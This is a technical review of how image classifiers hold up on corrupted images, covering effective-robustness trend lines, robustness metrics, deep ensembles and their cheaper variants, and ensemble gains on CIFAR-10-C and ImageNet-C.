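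Differences in training may account for the discrepancy. The collection contains two versions of a 152-layer ResNet from different sources, with essentially the same architecture. One has 78.3% accuracy on clean images and 47.8% on corrupted ones, and the other has 77.4% and 50.0%. The version that is less accurate on clean images is about 2 points better on corrupted ones, a difference as large as DenseNet-121's advantage over ResNet-50. A difference of 2 or 3 points between networks from different sources is therefore weak evidence about their architectures.

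Many of the models with special training or architectures were well above the trend on corrupted images. But among models other than the ordinary ones, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs. The correlation was higher, at 0.61 and 0.52, for two test sets made of single video frames. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open, but a natural explanation is that video frames often have motion blur and compression damage.

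### Where the linear trend is weak

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends across a much wider range of models and tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern convolutional networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including those of checkpoints saved during training. Instead of logits, they used the very similar probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

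For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the strength of the trend depended on the corruption. It was strong for fog (*R*² of 0.99), and for brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter and saturate (about 0.94 or higher). Six of these eight are among the 15 main types, while spatter and saturate belong to the validation set. The nine main types not listed are the three noise types, glass, motion and zoom blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Miller and colleagues saw no linear trend for several corruptions. Gaussian noise had one of the weakest fits, with an *R*² of 0.44.

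They traced the problem with noise to its statistical structure. In their theoretical model there are two categories with normally distributed data, and the classifier adds up weighted input values and checks whether the sum is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(*m*/*s*), where *m* is the average distance of a category from the decision boundary and *s* is the spread around that average. Suppose that a shift multiplies every such distance by *α* and every spread by *γ*. Then

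$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy}),$$

which is a straight line on the probit scale. If *α*/*γ* is 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy gets about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. The full theorem also allows the categories to move in a random direction, and shows that the resulting departure from the line shrinks as the number of input values grows.

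Ordinary Gaussian noise breaks the assumption about the spread because it adds the same amount of variation to every feature, whereas features of real images vary by very different amounts. For example, two classifiers might each use a single feature, with an average distance of 2 and a spread of 1 for classifier A, and 0.2 and 0.1 for classifier B. Both have a ratio of 2 and hence a clean accuracy of 97.7%. Adding noise with a spread of 1 to both features lowers A's ratio to 2/√2 and its accuracy to 92%. B's accuracy falls to 58%, not far above chance, because its signal is much smaller than the noise. Clean accuracy doesn't predict this difference. If the spread of the noise were equal to each feature's own spread, both classifiers would get 92%.

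Miller and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that it varied most where the images vary most. The *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence that the mismatch in structure causes much of the scatter under noise. They report no comparable test for blur or compression.

For many of the corruptions, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but the researchers could not identify why. Noise also separates architectures on images of handwritten Tamil characters. In the corruption benchmark *uTHCD-C* (2026), models with similar clean accuracy differed sharply under Gaussian noise, and the gaps between architectures were largest under Gaussian and shot noise.

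A high *R*² can also hide differences that matter in practice. Miller and colleagues' models range from crude classifiers of raw pixels to strong convolutional networks, and across such a wide range even a rough relationship accounts for most of the variation. If the best networks departed from the trend by 3 or 4 points, the *R*² would barely change, yet the gains claimed for many methods in this field are about that size.

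### What happens during training

Clean accuracy also rises while a single network is being trained. Miller and colleagues saved ResNets after each of 350 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set and tested every saved copy. As training continued, the copies moved up the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on foggy images that fully trained models follow. Longer training therefore improved accuracy on foggy images by about as much as the gain in clean accuracy predicted, with no sign of a later decline.

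*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026) seems to contradict this. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues, the layers nearest the input are most robust early in training and become less so later. They passed clean and corrupted copies of the same images through a ResNet-18 at different stages of training and measured how similar the resulting features were. In the layers nearest the input, the similarity fell as training went on, particularly for severe corruptions. In the deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear decline.

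However, these measurements describe features inside the network. Yang and colleagues do not report the whole network's corrupted accuracy at each epoch, so their results do not show that it fell while clean accuracy rose. The two studies are compatible if the later layers learn to compensate for less stable features in the earlier ones. Fog is also one of the best-behaved corruptions, and the pattern over training may differ under noise.

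Yang and colleagues then tried two ways to preserve the early state. One freezes the early layers after a few epochs while the rest of the network continues to learn. The other resets the early layers to a saved state partway through training and then changes them very slowly. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 39.2% accurate on ImageNet-C. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and resetting to 43.1%.

Combining these methods with other training techniques often lowered clean accuracy. With AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen alterations to the training images, clean accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 74.3% under either method, while the mCE improved from 73.2 to 70.6 with freezing and 69.7 with resetting. These networks did better on corrupted images despite doing worse on clean ones, so they must have gained effective robustness.

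The gains are better supported than the explanation in the paper's title. In a test on 100 ImageNet categories, Yang and colleagues varied the epoch at which they froze the early layers from 0 to 40, and robustness declined slightly as the epoch increased. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights. If that works as well as freezing later, the benefit probably comes more from preventing the early layers from adapting too closely to clean images than from anything robust they learn at the start.

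*Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes another training method for corruption robustness, reports a similar pattern. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 69.2% accuracy on clean images and 32.9% on ImageNet-C. Eight networks trained with the new method from different random seeds had 68.2 to 68.5% clean accuracy and 34.2 to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The paper calls the variation between seeds minimal, which is true of clean accuracy, but accuracy on ImageNet-C varied by 3.4 points, more than the weakest run's 1.3-point gain over the ordinary network. Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can therefore differ by several points on corrupted images because of the random seed alone.

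Training on altered images, known as data augmentation, can also affect clean accuracy and robustness differently. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared five augmentation methods on four image datasets and found only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. Every combination of better and worse results occurred, including better clean accuracy with worse robustness.

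Evidence on network size is mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which changes to the picture grow gradually stronger, compares different sizes of DeiT3, a family of networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. The larger networks lost less accuracy. After controlling for clean accuracy, however, size had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy on the changed pictures, so the larger networks did slightly worse than their clean accuracy would predict. This conflicts with Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for larger DenseNets and ResNeXts. Neither result is conclusive, because the two studies use different pictures, networks and methods of controlling for clean accuracy, and a single family has few sizes to compare.

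### Which yardstick is fairer?

Relative mCE and effective robustness are both meant to adjust for clean accuracy, but they use different baselines for how an ordinary network would behave. Under relative mCE, two networks are equally robust if they lose the same number of percentage points of accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, instead divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, so two networks are equally robust if they keep the same share of their clean accuracy. Effective robustness takes its baseline from the behaviour of real networks rather than from a rule fixed in advance.

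The table applies all three ideas to models from Taori and colleagues' collection. The last column gives each model's distance, in percentage points, from the line fitted to the five ResNets. AlexNet, the adversarially trained network and EfficientNet-B5, a more accurate convolutional network, have accuracies outside the range used to fit the line, so their distances are measured from an extension of it.

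| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share kept (%) | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | 35.0 | 38 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 57.9 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 55 | +8.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 43.5 | 30.9 | 58 | +2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 34.5 | 55 | −2.1 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 65 | +4.9 |
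| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | 60.3 | 22.8 | 73 | +4.6 |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 lose almost the same number of accuracy points on corrupted images, so they look about equally robust on a score based on points lost. But ResNet-50 keeps a far larger share of its accuracy than AlexNet does, and about the same share as the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network ranks first when the models are compared with the line, although only AlexNet has a lower corrupted accuracy in the table.

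Ordinary networks lose fewer points to corruption as their clean accuracy rises, rather than a constant number. On the ResNet trend line, a network with 65% clean accuracy would get about 30% on corrupted images, a loss of 35 points, while one with 80% would get about 50%, a loss of 30. Neither is more robust than the trend predicts, yet the more accurate one would have a clearly better relative mCE. Relative mCE therefore tends to overstate the robustness of very accurate networks. Part of the low relative mCE of ResNeXt-101, and of the small loss of EfficientNet-B5, is expected from their clean accuracy.

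This makes effective robustness the fairer measure of whether a gain in accuracy on corrupted images exceeds what the gain on clean images would bring. But the result depends on which models count as ordinary and on the range of accuracies they cover. Under some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, clean and corrupted accuracy are so loosely related that the "expected" accuracy means little. The trend can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when noisy training data is combined with many input features that are irrelevant to the category, models with higher accuracy on ordinary data can do worse on shifted data.

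Relative mCE is easier to compute, since it needs only one network's results and AlexNet's published errors, and it remains useful for comparing networks with nearly equal clean accuracy. The most convincing way to test a change to a given network, such as an added blur layer, is to train the network with and without the change, using the same settings and several random seeds, and compare the gain on each corruption type with that of a larger ordinary network of the same family that matches the changed network's clean accuracy. Because results vary among ordinary networks and between seeds, a single run 1 or 2 points above the trend is not good evidence of added robustness.

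## Why does averaging several networks reduce error, and what limits it on corrupted images?

Networks that start training from different random weights make partly different mistakes, even with the same architecture, training images and settings. Averaging their predictions cancels some of their mistakes, but not the ones that most networks share. The benefit therefore depends on how often the networks disagree, and on whether most of them are right when they do.

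### Training a deep ensemble

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose an architecture and a number of networks, *M*, which form the *members* of the ensemble. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member on the whole training set, with the pictures in a different random order. The members do not interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines.
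4. To classify a picture, run it through all the members and average their probabilities for each category. The ensemble predicts the category with the highest average.

If *p*ₘ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that member *m* gives to category *y* for picture *x*, the ensemble's probability is

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

Suppose three members of an ensemble each assign probabilities to "dog", "wolf" and "fox", in that order, of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The averages are about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17, so the ensemble predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.47, compared with the members' own confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they favour different categories. The lower confidence usually helps, since single networks tend to be overconfident.

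An older method, bagging, trains each ensemble member on a different random sample of the training images, drawn with replacement, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and a random image order created enough variety without it.

### Cheaper variants

Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. Most of the cheaper variants save by letting the members share something.

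In *MC dropout*, the averaged networks share all their weights. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and normally all units are active after training. MC dropout keeps switching units off at test time, classifies each picture several times and averages the results, so only the set of active units varies. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as an ensemble with shared weights. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library that includes most of these methods, instead lists it among the add-ons for networks that are already trained.

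*BatchEnsemble*, from Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, shares one weight matrix *W* per layer. Member *i* has two short lists of numbers of its own, *rᵢ* with one number per input of the layer and *sᵢ* with one per output. Its weights are

$$W_i = W\circ (r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The member's weight between input *j* and output *k* is thus the shared weight times the *j*-th number in *rᵢ* and the *k*-th in *sᵢ*. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. For a whole ResNet-32 with four members, Wen and colleagues report about 10% more parameters than for a single network. Four separate networks would need 300% more.

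*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) describes an ensemble whose members share no weights but are narrower than an ordinary network. The *M* members sit side by side in one large network. Grouped convolutions keep them separate by computing each feature map from only one group of the previous layer's maps. Each member has *α*/*M* times the width of an ordinary network. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the *M* members together have *M*(*α*/*M*)² = *α*²/*M* times as many weights as one ordinary network. With *M* = 4 and *α* = 2, each member has a quarter of the weights of an ordinary network, so the four together are the same size as one. With *α* = 4, each member has full width, and the four amount to a full deep ensemble.

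In *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025) share most of the training among the ensemble's members. They train one parent network for 200 passes through the training set, copy it, add different random noise to each copy's weights, and train each copy for another 50 passes. Ten members need 200 + 10 × 50 = 700 passes, or 35% of the 2,000 needed to train them separately, but classifying an image still requires running all ten networks.

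Hyperparameter ensembles add variety by combining networks trained with different hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, such as the dropout rate or the strength of the penalty on large weights. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, train many networks with random settings and build an ensemble greedily, adding the network that most improves the ensemble's score on held-out pictures at each step. They then retrain the selected settings from several random starts and repeat the greedy selection on the enlarged pool. For *M* members, this takes up to about *M*² trainings on top of the initial search, so it needs far more computation than a deep ensemble. The hyper-batch ensemble, a version that needs less computation, builds on BatchEnsemble and learns the members and their settings in a single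 training run.

Laurent and colleagues compared several of these methods on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, with four members in each ensemble.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | NLL | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-add operations per picture (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.1 | 0.211 | 23.5 | 1.30 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.9 | 0.255 | 23.6 | 5.19 |
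| Packed-Ensembles | 95.9 | 0.137 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 0.136 | 94.1 | 5.19 |

Packed-Ensembles nearly matched the deep ensemble here with fewer parameters than a single network, because of a further division into groups. They did less well with the smaller ResNet-18, reaching 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for one network and 95.1% for a deep ensemble. This may be because narrowing an already small network leaves the ensemble's members too weak. BatchEnsemble saves memory but not computation, because every member still processes the image. It can still be faster than separate networks, since all members run in one parallel batch.

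### How correlation limits the gain

Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times, each time collecting a new training set and training *M* networks on it. For one test picture, a network's probability for the true category will vary between repetitions, with some variance *s*². Networks from the same repetition have learned from the same pictures, so their predictions are correlated. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are *M* variances of *s*² and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of *rs*², and dividing the sum by *M* divides its variance by *M*²:

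$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M^2}\left[M s^2+M(M-1)\,r s^2\right]=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, the average of five members has 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 times the variance of a single network. Using fifty members reduces this only to 0.51, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. Halving the correlation to 0.25 reduces it further, to 0.4 with five members. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) therefore recommends making the members as uncorrelated as possible.

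Besides variance, the error includes *bias*, the gap between the average prediction over all possible training runs and the ideal prediction. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that an ensemble of randomised models has the same bias as any one of them, so averaging does not reduce it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that on clean images the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.04, with *r* = 0.5. Averaging five networks reduces the expected squared error from 0.050 to 0.034, or by 32%. If a corruption raises the squared bias to 0.16 and leaves the variance unchanged, averaging reduces the error from 0.200 to 0.184, or by 8%. A real corruption will probably raise the variance too, which gives averaging more error to remove, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether ensembles help more or less on corrupted images.

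Tumer and Ghosh's *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* relates variance to the error rate. Each trained classifier places the boundary between two categories slightly off its ideal position, and the extra errors are roughly proportional to the average squared offset. If the classifiers are unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, averaging *N* of them divides the extra errors by *N*. With unavoidable errors of 10% and extra errors of 5%, averaging five such classifiers would lower the total from 15% to 11%. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the classifiers share, because that bias shifts every boundary the same way.

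### NLL has a guarantee that accuracy lacks

An ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members. The reason is Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) the value at an average is at most the average of the values. The negative logarithm is convex, so if *pₘ* is member *m*'s probability for the true category,

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\ln p_m\right).$$

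If one ensemble member gives the true category a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.1, their NLLs are 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.26. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.45, which has an NLL of 0.80. This is lower than the members' average NLL but higher than the better member's.

The inequality holds for every image, clean or corrupted, and so for any test set. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, extend it to ensembles of different sizes. A five-member ensemble's prediction is the average of the five four-member predictions obtained by leaving out each member in turn. Applying Jensen's inequality to those five predictions shows that removing a random member cannot lower the NLL on average. So adding members never raises the expected NLL, as long as no member is known in advance to be better than the others, although a particular new member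 can still raise the NLL.

Accuracy has no such guarantee because the error on a picture, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, is not a convex function of the probabilities. Suppose there are two categories, and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three members are right, but their average probability is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong. The ensemble's NLL is still lower than the members' average NLL, at 0.92 compared with 1.17.

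Mattei and Garreau demonstrated the difference with an MC dropout network that distinguished two kinds of skin lesion. As they averaged more predictions, the NLL on the test images fell steadily, while accuracy had no clear trend. They then split the images by whether a very large ensemble would classify them correctly. As ensemble size grew, accuracy rose on the images the very large ensemble got right and fell on those it got wrong.

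### When most members are wrong

A majority vote makes the reason clear. Suppose there are two categories and three members, each of which is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right})=q^3+3q^2(1-q).$$

For *q* = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the vote raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. For *q* = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. Both effects grow with more members, and with five the accuracies are 68.3% and 31.7%. The argument goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who used it in 1785 to study juries.

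Once the training set is fixed, separately trained members are independent draws on any one picture, and *q* is the share of random starts that lead to a right answer on it. *q* varies from picture to picture. If it is 0.6 on half the pictures and 0.4 on the other half, a single member has an accuracy of 50%. The three-member vote also has an accuracy of 50%, because it gains as much on the first half as it loses on the second.

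Averaging helps on pictures that most members tend to classify correctly. Good networks are usually right on clean pictures, so this covers most of them, but it covers fewer pictures after a severe corruption. The members all learned from the same clean pictures and none trained on the corruption, so they may make the same mistakes on corrupted pictures. For example, if heavy blur hides a cheetah's spots, most members might answer "lion", and a larger ensemble would give that answer more reliably.

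With many categories, an ensemble can be right even when fewer than half of its members are. If 40% of members choose the true category and the other 60% scatter over a dozen wrong ones, a large ensemble will be right. It fails when one wrong category gets more support than the true one. Mattei and Garreau's proof that larger ensembles eventually get worse covers only an extreme case, in which the true category has the lowest average score. Between these cases, the outcome depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

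A test on CIFAR-10-C fits this account. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that at the highest severity, a deep ensemble of ResNet-18s had a much lower NLL than a single network (1.68 vs. 2.55) but only slightly higher accuracy (57.5% vs. 55.8%).

### Why separately trained members disagree

A neural network can fit the training pictures about equally well with many different sets of weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether these sets of weights also produce different predictions. They measured disagreement, the share of test pictures to which two networks assign different categories. They compared predictions rather than weights because two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

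Fort and colleagues found that copies of a network saved at different points of one training run mostly agreed, while networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more. They also made variants of one trained network by applying dropout, moving its weights in random directions, and drawing new weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last stages of training. Even when a variant's weights were far from the original's, its predictions stayed similar. Variants whose predictions differed more were also less accurate. Separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

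Fort and colleagues argue that each random start leads to a different region of good solutions, while sampling around one solution stays within its region. Both the starting weights and the order of the pictures contributed to the disagreement, but the starting weights mattered more.

Disagreement also depended on the images. Fort and colleagues measured how far the members' probabilities were from their average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. On CIFAR-10-C, separately trained networks diverged most, and the gap between them and the other methods was larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 categories, the divergence was 0.384 for separate networks and 0.034 for variants drawn from the simpler of the two normal distributions. Variants that agree with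 each other are about as overconfident together as alone, so averaging them improves the NLL only slightly. However, the networks in these two tests were small, with an accuracy of about 71% on clean images.

Networks trained separately still make many of the same errors. If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten categories made independent mistakes, they would disagree on about 19% of pictures by Fort and colleagues' formula. Real pairs disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicts, so there is room for methods that produce more varied ensemble members.

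The members of a Noisy Deep Ensemble all start as copies of one trained network, so the noise added to their weights must be strong enough to move them away from that network's solution. Sakai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the noise was weak, which they attribute to the copies returning to the parent's solution. Their best setting for ResNet-18 added noise to 80% of the weights, at a scale far above the usual size of weights in such a network. Much of the variety among the copies may therefore come from restarting training almost from scratch.

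Lack of variety is a more serious problem for BatchEnsemble. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, Zamyatin and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.176 between the members of a deep ensemble, 0.088 between MC dropout predictions, and only 0.008 between the members of a BatchEnsemble. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and rarely disagreed. However, MC dropout was about as accurate as the deep ensemble on the corrupted images despite its lower divergence, so variety did not translate directly into accuracy.

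Wen and colleagues had reported better results for BatchEnsemble, with 95.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.3% for a single network and 96.3% for a full ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider networks and trained them for much longer. Laurent and colleagues' results partly support this. BatchEnsemble was 1.1 to 1.2 points less accurate than a single network with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but 0.2 points more accurate with a larger Wide ResNet. Even with the Wide ResNet, its NLL was slightly worse than the single network's.

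## How much do ensembles gain on corrupted images, and is it more than a larger network gains?

In the most detailed published results, an ensemble of ten networks is about 3 percentage points more accurate than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ensembling usually improves the predicted probabilities too, sometimes even when it hardly changes accuracy. But a single network that matches the ensemble on clean images appears to do about as well on shifted ones, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each needs.

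### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ways of getting reliable probabilities from a neural network when the test images differ from the training images. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, and tested both on 16 corruption types at five severities, or 80 conditions per dataset. The methods included a single network, MC dropout with 128 predictions per image, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and several methods that learn a probability distribution over the weights.

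They also tested *temperature scaling*, which divides a trained network's raw scores by one constant before the softmax. The constant is chosen to give the best probabilities on held-out clean pictures. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling changes the network's confidence but never its accuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues found that every method they tested became less accurate and less well calibrated as corruption severity increased. The deep ensemble was the most accurate under corruption on both datasets. Enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 networks still helped, but five gave most of the benefit. The paper shows accuracy by severity only in box plots, so exact figures have to come from later work.

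### Accuracy at each severity

Sakai and colleagues give such figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. They compared one network, a standard ensemble of ten, and their Noisy Deep Ensemble, which is made by adding noise to copies of one trained network and retraining them. For the Noisy Deep Ensemble, the table shows the version with normally distributed noise. Severity 0 is the clean test set, and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

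| Severity | Single network (%) | Noisy Deep Ensemble (%) | Standard ensemble (%) | Gain of standard ensemble (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 2.5 | 5 |

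The standard ensemble gains more points of accuracy on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, but a single network also makes far more errors on corrupted pictures. The ensemble reduces the number of errors by about a fifth on clean pictures, and this reduction shrinks steadily to about a twentieth at severity 5. One would expect this if severe corruption mainly adds mistakes that most of the networks share.

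The Noisy Deep Ensemble beats the single network at every severity, but it keeps less of the standard ensemble's gain on corrupted images than on clean ones. Sakai and colleagues nevertheless describe the two ensembles as performing similarly on corrupted images. With normally distributed noise, the Noisy Deep Ensemble achieves 87% of the standard ensemble's gain on clean images and 61% of its average gain over the five severities. With uniform noise, the shares are 94% and 47%. A substitute that takes less compute can therefore nearly match a full ensemble on clean images and still be clearly worse on corrupted ones.

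These results have two weaknesses. Sakai and colleagues do not report how much accuracy on corrupted images varies between runs. Their single ResNet-18 is also only 89.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.0% for Laurent and colleagues' ResNet-18, and a weakly trained network may make more errors that averaging can correct. Zamyatin and colleagues' ensemble of ResNet-18s gained only 1.7 points at severity 5.

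### Gains in the probabilities

Ovadia and colleagues published numbers for NLL and ECE. The table gives the median over all corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| MC dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
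| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

The ensemble's median NLL is about 0.47 lower than the single network's on both datasets. For one image, a drop that large means the true class gets about 1.6 times as much probability.

Temperature scaling helps to show where the ensemble's improvement comes from, because it adjusts one number and can only correct a network's confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it gives a single network a little over half of the ensemble's reduction in median NLL (0.25 of 0.47). On ImageNet, it gives only about a sixth (0.075 of 0.47).

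Temperature scaling is less reliable under severe corruption because the temperature was chosen on clean images. In the worst-calibrated quarter of the ImageNet conditions, the ECE was at least 0.129 with temperature scaling and at least 0.053 with the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 0.180 and 0.110.

On ImageNet, MC dropout improves only calibration. The network's confidence matches its accuracy better, but it is no better at telling the categories apart. The median ECE with MC dropout is less than half that of the single network, but the NLL is higher. The *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true category, 0 for the others), is also slightly worse, at 0.754 compared with 0.733.

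Ensembling can also worsen calibration while improving accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Sakai and colleagues' standard ensemble raised accuracy from 73.5% to 77.4% and lowered the NLL from 1.17 to 0.98, but its ECE rose slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058. Averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, so an ensemble of networks that are only mildly overconfident can end up underconfident.

### Shared weights and varied settings

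Wen and colleagues report that a four-member BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, runs three times as fast at test time as four separate networks. They describe its accuracy and uncertainty as competitive with a typical ensemble's, including on data unlike the training set. But Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members were nearly identical on CIFAR-10-C, which makes the claim of competitive performance hard to accept as a general result.

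One possible reason for the conflict is that BatchEnsemble splits each training batch among its members. With four members and an ordinary batch size, each member trains on only a quarter of the images. Wen and colleagues recommend larger batches to compensate. A comparison that keeps the usual batch size and training length may therefore underestimate the method.

Wenzel and colleagues report that their hyperparameter ensembles, which vary the hyperparameters as well as the random initialization, outperformed deep ensembles of the same size. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, for example, they did better at several ensemble sizes. Both kinds of ensemble take the same compute to run, but hyperparameter ensembles need far more training. The result shows that varying the hyperparameters helps, but not that it is the best use of a fixed amount of training.

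### CORE-STACK+ and its mCE

A newer method combines networks of different types. Mohammad (2026), in *CORE-STACK+*, started with 14 publicly available ImageNet networks, including ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches). The method has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the networks' predictions are, using a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships. When two are nearly redundant, drop the less accurate one.
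2. For each picture, compute summaries of the remaining predictions, such as their mean and spread, and let a small network decide how much weight each summary gets.
3. Fit a linear model that turns the predictions and summaries into a final answer, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Blend several of these fitted models, giving more weight to those that the data support better.

Six of the 14 networks remained. The combination was 85.4% accurate on clean ImageNet images, compared with 83.6% for a five-member deep ensemble and 83.1% for the best single network.

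On ImageNet-C, the paper's abstract reports an mCE 4.2 points lower than that of deep ensembles, but the results table gives 53.5 and 58.7, a difference of 5.2. The 4.2 matches the difference for digital corruptions alone (49.2 compared with 53.4), so it may have been copied from the wrong column. The difference was largest for noise, at 7.4 points.

The paper's mCE also differs from the standard one. For every method, the overall figure is exactly the average of four group averages, so the six digital corruption types count as much as the four noise types. The paper mentions 19 types but lists only 18. It does not state whether it divides by AlexNet's errors. One column subtracts each method's clean error from its mCE, which would make sense only if the mCE were an ordinary error rate.

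Neither reading of the mCE fits well with other results. If it is an error rate, the best single network misclassifies 64.2% of corrupted pictures, while EfficientNet-B5, which has the same clean accuracy in Taori and colleagues' collection, misclassifies about 40%. If it is relative to AlexNet, the best network's error would still be around 50%. The column of differences also contains an error. It lists 35.7 for CORE-STACK+, but subtracting the clean error of 14.6 from 53.5 gives 38.9. By the paper's definition, CORE-STACK+ therefore leads deep ensembles in this column by about 3.4 points, not the reported 6.4.

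CORE-STACK+ also uses about 1.6 times as much computation per picture as the deep ensemble. Mohammad reports that CORE-STACK+ needs 0.59 of the computation of all 14 networks, and the deep ensemble needs 0.36. In the list of contributions, Mohammad writes that CORE-STACK+ needs 41% less computation than deep ensembles, but the 41% reduction is relative to running all 14 networks.

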